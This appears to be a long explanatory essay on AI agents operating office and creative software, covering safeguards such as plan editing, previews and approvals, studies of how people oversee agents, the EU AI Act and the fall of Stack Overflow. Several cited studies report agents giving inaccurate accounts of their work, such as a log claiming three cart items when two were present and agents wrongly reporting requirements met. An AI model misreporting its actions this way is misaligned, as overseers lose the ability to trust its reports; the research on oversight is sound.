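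The test should cover all four parts of understanding a tool. It could ask people to predict what a formula will show after someone inserts a row, find an error in a finished workbook, repair it, and build a small table from scratch. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) distinguishes tasks that people can get right just by having the correct verdict from tasks that require them to do the check. For the questions about errors, "Is this total correct?" is a poor choice because half of those who guess will be right. It is much better to ask which cell makes the total wrong and what it should contain.

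Good spreadsheets made during the sessions can't replace this test, just as practice scores couldn't replace one in Bastani and colleagues' trial. *Verification Learning Theory* cites a similar result from Wiles and colleagues, who found that management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

The study should also give every participant an agent again and ask them to approve or reject workbooks it has made, some with planted errors, because most people who learn Excel this year will go on to use it with an agent. If the guided group is better at writing formulas by hand but no better at spotting an agent's mistakes, critics of direct control will have shown that a skill fades, but not that this makes anyone's work less safe.

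The researchers should compare the groups as they assigned them, including people in the guided group who clicked through without reading. Leaving those people out would make guidance look better than it is, because those who remain are probably more eager to learn. Logs could still help explain the result if they record how long people work on a problem before asking for help, as Wu and colleagues did with their logic puzzles, as well as how often they ask.

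Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose the guided group scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than the agent group, a modest difference that an employer might still care about. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² people, or roughly 175. With three groups, and a fifth of the participants dropping out before the test, the researchers would have to recruit about 660. Comparing halves of each group, split by task set or test date, would require even more people.

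A large difference in favour of guidance, especially in finding errors, would be good evidence for making it the default for beginners. If the agent group did as well as the others, the time saved would be a strong argument for using the agent. If the guided group did no better than the group with the manual, guidance would still be a more pleasant way to get through unfamiliar tasks, as participants in the AskEase study found it, but companies would have no grounds for advertising it as a way to learn.

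## Ways to keep the user informed while the model acts

Companies can build designs that fall between an assistant that only explains and an agent that does everything. In these designs, the model does the work while the user sees, decides or corrects something along the way. This could keep much of an agent's speed, provided that users notice what matters at those points.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. On the paper's ten-point scale for decisions and actions, the machine offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level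 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the machine acts. At level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a spreadsheet. The agent has to read the list, find records that seem to describe the same person, choose which record to keep, and delete the others. The manager could let the agent do the first two steps alone, since a mistake there changes nothing in the file, and then choose which records to keep. This is roughly the division that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended for high-risk work. However, a manager who sees only the pairs the agent flags won't learn about the duplicates it missed.

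### What each safeguard asks of the user

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the safeguard to the possible damage. A log and a later check may be enough when an agent is only navigating a program, but high-impact actions generally need a preview or an approval. Safeguards also differ in what they require the user to know.

One way is to show the user a plan they can edit before the agent acts. The agent might propose deleting every row whose email address already appears higher up. To correct this, the manager has to know that some couples share an email address, which is knowledge about customers, not Excel. They also have to notice that the plan leaves out which of two matching rows will be kept, which is the first. If the oldest records are at the top, the newer row with the customer's new phone number will be deleted.

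A preview shows the actual changes before the model makes them, often as a diff, which marks the differences between the old and new versions. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher, gives the example of the diff that programmers see before they accept an agent's code. A manager who read far enough through a preview of 212 rows marked for deletion would see the phone numbers that would be lost. If the preview shows a script, the user has to be able to read code. Cohoon cites the usability expert Jakob Nielsen's advice to show people the output in whatever form is easiest to judge. For the customer list, that might be the ten pairs of records that differ most.

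The agent can also leave its steps in the file in a form that the user can change later, like a Blender modifier that it adds but doesn't apply. In the spreadsheet, it could mark suspected duplicates in a new column and hide those rows with a filter. The manager then doesn't have to spot a mistake immediately, as they would with an approval prompt. But people who use the file have to know that the hidden rows exist, because Excel's SUM function will include them in totals.

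Undo requires almost nothing of users until something goes wrong, when they have to notice the problem and know how far back to go. A checkpoint, a copy saved before the agent started, helps when the program has discarded its undo history. But if the manager discovers the missing phone numbers two weeks later, restoring the checkpoint also removes the customers added since. To avoid that, the manager has to know how to copy the old rows into the current data. A checkpoint also can't recall a sent email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115, recommends that tools make it clearer which actions a user can reverse.

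Narrow functions limit what can go wrong. For example, a connector could offer a "remove duplicates" function that rejects any column name not in the sheet. This check protects even users who don't know about it, because the developer built it into the function. But the agent can still choose the wrong column from those in the sheet. If it matched contacts on "company" instead of "email", it would delete all but one contact at every firm. The user still has to know which column identifies a person and check which one the agent chose.

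Finally, the agent can work without interruption except to ask questions at consequential points. Someone has to decide in advance which points those are, and the user has to understand the questions. The manager might say yes to "Delete 212 rows?" without understanding what it would remove, but can answer "These two customers share an email address but have different phone numbers. Are they the same person?"

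People seem to like being asked for confirmation partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others (a different team from the one that compared clicks with commands) in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. But this preference doesn't show that checkpoints help people catch more errors. In another study they cite, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either alternative did. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

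A refusal can also be ambiguous. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete row 40, they may mean "keep that row" or "stop deleting things". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect approval fatigue.

### When users edit the plan and approve the steps

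*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two of these safeguards on 248 people recruited online. Each person supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent's original plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct result.

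| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Weekday alarms (correct plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |

The overall differences could be due to chance, but some individual tasks show when user involvement helps. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it sometimes made it worse. In the Japan trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People who reviewed its actions could catch this, but more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result.

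He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, between 3% and 21% distrusted each flawed plan. Editing didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones, and approving actions didn't help them judge whether the results were good.

The people who could neither edit nor approve were the most confident in the plans and their execution, but they got no more correct results than those who did both. Taking part made people less confident. Because the agent failed on nearly half of the tasks, this might have been an improvement if people had doubted the tasks it failed.

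Taking part also had drawbacks. People who worked on the plan reported more mental demand and frustration, and those who reviewed actions reported more effort. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes but paid the group that did both for an extra ten minutes.

Of 717 runs with a plan of the highest quality, 235 still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong parameter, which might be a date or an amount. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked only the plan, and a user who does the same would miss these errors.

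A current model would write better plans than GPT-3.5, so users would have fewer flaws to fix but just as many chances to spoil a correct plan. This makes editing plans less attractive for routine tasks. Editing may still be worthwhile when only the user knows what they want, but He and colleagues used tasks with fixed correct answers, so they didn't test this.

### Ways to show what an agent did

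Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and often screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose existing safeguards let users edit its plan, take over the browser, and approve actions that can't be undone.

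In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. People found the trace long and repetitive. One participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

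The second study tested three shorter summaries on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a list of the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the list. They took about seven, five and nine minutes respectively. The comparison is only rough because each design came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

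For the final study, the researchers built the list into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

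| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one, seconds | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence when missing one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, but when they missed one, they were more confident with the new design. They also seemed to find errors faster with it, though that could easily be due to chance. The difference in confidence is barely statistically significant, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, some of them by the same people. Still, a company that tested such a display by asking users how confident they felt would have judged it a success.

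Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers had filled in the list by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The list of assumptions seems more promising, because it shows users choices they can disagree with. For example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. A user could correct that without knowing anything about software.

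### When the automatic checks pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when automatic checks miss a mistake. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to do six small Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

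Participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. People who caught one hidden defect and missed another usually rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

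Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' claim that people who know less also check less well. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, they rated their own skill, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The result also concerns knowledge of the language the agent wrote in, so it applies more readily to knowing Excel formulas than to knowing where a menu is.

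### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and they propose remedies that companies building agents and employers using them could adopt. Some of these deliberately add friction. Users could record their own recommendation before seeing the agent's, or choose whether to see the agent's at all. When users approve something important, the program could prompt them to state what assumption their approval rests on.

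Employers could also require breaks and rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They could have people regularly work without the tool, so that someone still understands the work well enough to judge an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues would also not let people approve work when they benefit from its approval, and would drop targets that reward quantity alone.

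They didn't test these remedies, but friction has some experimental support from simpler systems. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but still followed it sometimes. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

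In a 1996 experiment relevant to rotation, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy briefly returned an automated monitoring task in a flight simulation to people. When the automation resumed, people caught more of its failures than before. This shows that a spell of manual work can restore attention within a session, but not that an analyst who builds one workbook a month by hand will remain good at it. Researchers would have to follow analysts for months to test that. Both rotation and regular practice are still proposals for people who supervise language-model agents.

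Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands used this method to measure attention. Dissanayake and colleagues offer limited evidence on whether planted errors also improve attention. Participants whose last task had visibly failed resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next one. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11, although this figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, an error makes people more attentive only briefly, so an employer would have to plant errors often, which would use up time the agent was supposed to save.

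The effects of feedback might last longer. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They then resolved 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36 before the feedback, though their confidence hardly changed. But everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain the improvement equally well.

Many of these remedies depend on having an employer. A freelance illustrator has nobody to rotate with and always benefits from approving the work. But people working alone can add friction with almost no effort by writing down what they expect before the agent reports its result. The office manager, for example, could estimate the number of duplicate customers. Someone who wrote "about 30" has a reason to look more closely if the agent reports 212, even if they have never used the command that removes duplicates.

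### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must build in suitable oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

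Under the article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for faults and remain aware of automation bias. Other parts of the article require that they can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These abilities resemble those that make up understanding a tool, except that the article doesn't require overseers to be able to do the work without the tool or to practise by hand.

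Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much, since teaching people about it in the earlier experiments did not reduce the number of events they missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital or bank decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour, and a warning from the provider can't make up for too little time. A separate article of the Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

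None of this applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has merely bought time.

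Most office and creative software will remain outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. The high-risk uses in Annex III include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, but not retouching photographs, modelling buildings in Blender or preparing a department's budget. An agent intended for ranking job applicants would normally count as high-risk, even if it worked in a spreadsheet. A company that repurposes a general-purpose agent for such a use may itself take on the provider's duties.

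The rules for products cover AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself. An agent that uses Fusion to design a bracket for a lift is generally neither, because it isn't part of the finished lift. The lift must still meet lift safety rules, so an inspection may catch a bracket that is too thin. But Article 14 wouldn't require the company that makes the agent to help the engineer notice the mistake before then.

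## What happens to shared knowledge of a program

An engineer who isn't sure about a bracket in Fusion can ask a colleague, search a forum or watch a tutorial. All of these depend on other people knowing the program, and critics of direct control expect fewer people to know it. Their prediction is hard to test because researchers can count the questions people post but have no comparable count of what people know.

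### How users teach each other

Suppose a beginner asks on a Blender forum why a building won't return to its old shape. One person replies that applying the Decimate modifier replaced the original mesh, and another adds that an earlier save may still contain it. The beginner gets an answer that anyone who finds the page over the next ten years can also use. The people who replied have practised explaining modifiers and may have learned something from each other.

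If an agent simplifies the building, the beginner may never hear of modifiers, and has no question to post until something breaks. Even then, they will probably ask the agent. Experts have less reason to visit a forum with few questions, and fewer beginners build enough scenes by hand to become experts. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decline may feed on itself, because contributors who get less help and company in return have less reason to contribute.

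The company that makes the program could speed this up. If most commands arrive from agents, it has a commercial reason to work on the API and neglect the menus and tutorials. The program then becomes harder to learn by hand, which gives people another reason to use an agent.

### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

The best measurements come from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database.

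| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions. Older months have had longer to lose questions that way, so the real fall is probably steeper.

ChatGPT can't explain all of Stack Overflow's decline, which began around 2014 according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. The monthly count had nearly halved before ChatGPT came out. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) separated ChatGPT's effect from such trends by comparing Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of the release.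 Relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by 15.6%. The votes that posts typically received hardly changed, so the missing posts don't seem to have been mainly bad ones.

The number of easy questions has fallen fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 30 programming languages and found that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. They also had a model sort by difficulty a sample of questions about Python, the most popular language on the site. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

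Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a much smaller total. If Python questions also fell by 80%, people asked about 20 questions for every 100 that the old trend would have produced. Of those 20, one was basic and about 11 were advanced, compared with 33 and 15 under the old trend. So people probably asked fewer advanced questions too, though the drop was far smaller than for basic ones.

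The loss of easy questions matters most to beginners, who have traditionally started with easy problems. In Python, the loss was concentrated in common topics, and questions declined most sharply overall in the most popular languages. If the same happens with spreadsheets, questions about lookup formulas will disappear before questions about obscure import settings.

Kim and colleagues found that people who had mainly answered questions, about 2% of users, posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release than in the year before. People who had mainly asked questions began to answer more, in text that increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, but the people they answered accepted a smaller share of these answers than before.

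### Whether the knowledge has gone

Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less knowledge. The old answers are still online, and a programmer who gets a good explanation from a chatbot doesn't need to post. A senior vice president at Stack Overflow, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), said predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with its disappearance. The company has an obvious interest in this view, but *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument. The data fit equally well if the same reasoning has moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it.

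Even so, Kim and colleagues note that a private chat, unlike a public one, isn't checked by other people or kept in a searchable archive. In the Blender example, the beginner might have learned why the mesh changed, but nobody would have mentioned the earlier save.

The timing suggests that direct control did not cause most of the decline. By December 2024, when agents that could operate a computer were still new, monthly questions had already fallen 84% from their November 2022 level. Programmers had presumably stopped posting mainly because chatbots answered their questions. An assistive interface that explained Blender well could therefore empty Blender's forums too. Critics who want models to help people do the work themselves should expect this loss under their proposal, although users might still know enough to help a colleague.

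Explanations from a language model could more than make up for a decline in forum posts. A beginner can ask as many follow-up questions as they need, at any hour, without annoying anyone. Anthropic is also giving students and staff on art and design programmes at three institutions, including the Rhode Island School of Design, access to Claude and the connectors. Teaching of this kind could keep people learning the programs after they stop posting about them.

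But models need sources for their explanations. Han and colleagues point out that developers trained early models partly on Stack Overflow's archive, and that OpenAI made a deal for the site's content in 2024. When Blender's next version changes how a modifier works, somebody has to find out what changed and write it down. Blender's documentation can cover much of this, and an agent can learn some of it by trying commands. People still bring new subjects to Stack Overflow, where the share of questions about OpenAI's API rose nearly nineteenfold after ChatGPT came out. By September 2026, though, the whole site was receiving about 32 questions a day.

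All of this evidence concerns programmers, who took up chatbots early and write down more of what they know than most people do. None of these studies looked separately at Blender, Excel or Photoshop, or tested what anyone knew. Coworkers have probably always shared much of what people know about Excel in person, and nobody counted those exchanges.

### A community for taking games apart

On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a hobbyist site that tracked the decompilation of video games, announced that it was closing. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the finished game to source code that people can read. A moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, according to Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, and the site's progress figures helped them stay motivated. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted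 Ports Strain the Community*, reports that the site's creator, Luke Street, switched off the public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects keep their pages and data.

Street accepted that AI speeds up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code, but complained that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" by how some people used it. Some took projects that volunteers were still working on, had AI finish a copy, and did little or nothing to help the original. Others raced to release PC versions that barely worked. In the statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Street also objected to people calling any PC version a decompilation, since the main purpose of decompilation had been research by people who love a game and want to understand it.

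This is one organiser's account, and much of it is about manners and credit. But it describes people getting a working product without the understanding that used to come with making it. Someone can use AI to get an old game running on a PC and still be unable to add a feature to it. That defeats the purpose for volunteers who wanted to know how the game worked, though it would matter less to most Photoshop users, who want a picture. AI may also help the researchers, because anyone can study the readable code years earlier.

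AI-generated contributions also take up the time of the people who maintain programs and know them best. Jannis Leidel closed Jazzband, an open-source collective that let every member change its projects' code, after a flood of such contributions. Leidel wrote in the closing note, quoted in Willison (2026), that only one in ten meets a project's standards. Since 30 June 2026, the game engine Godot has required contributors to write all the code they submit, according to Game Industry Library's *Godot makes the right call in blocking AI code in their engine* (2026). The article defends the rule by arguing that contributors need to know the engine's structure well for new features to fit.

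These cases are better evidence that maintainers are overworked than that they know less. They are also a skewed sample, because a project that copes well with AI contributions has no reason to announce that it is closing.

### The dispute over Blender

In late April 2026, the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic was becoming a Corporate Patron of its development fund. Thacker (2026), in *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender's latest Corporate Patron*, put the contribution at €240,000 a year, roughly the salaries of four developers. The money was meant to support core development, particularly the Python API that scripts and language models use to control Blender. The official connector for Claude, built by the Foundation's experimental programme, came out at about the same time.

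Some users called the patronage a smart move, while others said they would never donate again. In *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*, published on 1 May, the Foundation's chairman, Siddi (2026), apologised for not consulting contributors first and announced that the Foundation would take the money as a single donation. Thacker (2026), in *Anthropic’s patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation*, reports that Siddi separately explained that a donation requires no formal relationship, whereas membership can involve displaying a logo and providing a contact. The 1 May statement didn't mention the connector.

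Many of the objections were to generative AI itself. One user in the Blender Artists forum discussion *From Blender MCP to 3D-Agent* wanted Blender and all related projects to ban anything made with generative AI. Another had nothing against the technology but objected to people violating copyright.

Other users objected to the source of the money, and some called it "bloody money", according to 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding*. They had also criticised donations from Google and Meta. Thacker estimated that each Corporate Patron provides around 7% of Blender's funding. Patrons have a contact on the board, and the Foundation discusses its annual plans with them, so they may have informal influence. But none can own or control the code, because it is open source.

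Neither objection depends on whether artists understand their tools. Someone who holds either one would presumably also oppose a connector that could only read the manual aloud, if Anthropic made the model and paid the Foundation. The change to a single donation addressed the concern about money, but not the concern that artists would stop learning Blender.

Some Blender teachers have that worry. In CG Cookie's *The Future of Blender*, which is about learning Blender rather than the donation, Spencer Magnuson says "the art is worth wasting time on". A colleague adds that people already have countless tutorials and now need to understand when and why to use a tool. This is close to the critics' case, but it is a belief about how artists develop, and neither offers a test of it.

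The Foundation defended the connector with an argument about software freedom. It maintains APIs so that individuals and companies can extend Blender, even for purposes outside its own mission, and considers this part of the freedom that Blender's open-source licence provides. The argument settles who may build a connector but leaves open whether using one is good for artists. In practice, refusing to provide an official connector would hardly have stopped anyone from delegating, because other people had already built unofficial ones. Artists who write their own scripts use the same API.

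Siddi added that Blender is "made by humans for humans" and that the Foundation has no plans to build generative AI into the program. He promised a clearer policy on AI, including its use in writing Blender's documentation. On the developers' forum, the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* adapts rules from the Fedora project, which makes a version of Linux, to cover contributions of code, documentation and translations. Documentation may matter most for shared knowledge, because both people and models learn from it.

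### Adobe, and software for agents first

Adobe's preview in November 2026 presented people and agents less as alternatives. Outside agents will be able to work in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects, changing the project files on the user's computer. Adobe says layers, vectors and video sequences will remain editable, so that professionals can step in at any moment and decide what to delegate.

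Adobe expects different users to want different amounts of control. According to TechRadar, Adobe vice president Deepa Subramaniam told journalists that the company is separating what its programs can do from the interfaces people have used, and that many users now start with a chatbot or agent. Product director Zorana Gee doubted that conversation would ever completely replace the controls, saying, "Words are hard." A photographer may want a very small adjustment that a model would misread or overdo.

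Editable layers give control only to people who know what layers are. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poster can open the file in Photoshop but may not know what to do there. That person may have had no skill to lose, but over time fewer people could become Photoshop experts, since some of today's professionals presumably began as casual users who had to open the program to fix one photograph.

There is little evidence that makers of feature-rich software now design for agents before people. Adobe is still building controls for people, such as a Photoshop feature that turns edits made by prompt into adjustable sliders. Expo, which makes tools for building mobile apps, wound down its own web-based agent in July 2026 because it expected to achieve more by working with the agents developers already use. This choice between agents shows little about how Expo treats people who work by hand. Lu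 and colleagues only suggested removing menus that an API can replace.

A clearer sign would be a feature that agents can call but has no button, or a manual that a company no longer keeps readable for people. Some changes made for agents would also help people. For example, if the developers of the mapping program QGIS added the missing command for reading a fill pattern's angle so that agents could check their work, people who write their own scripts could use it too.
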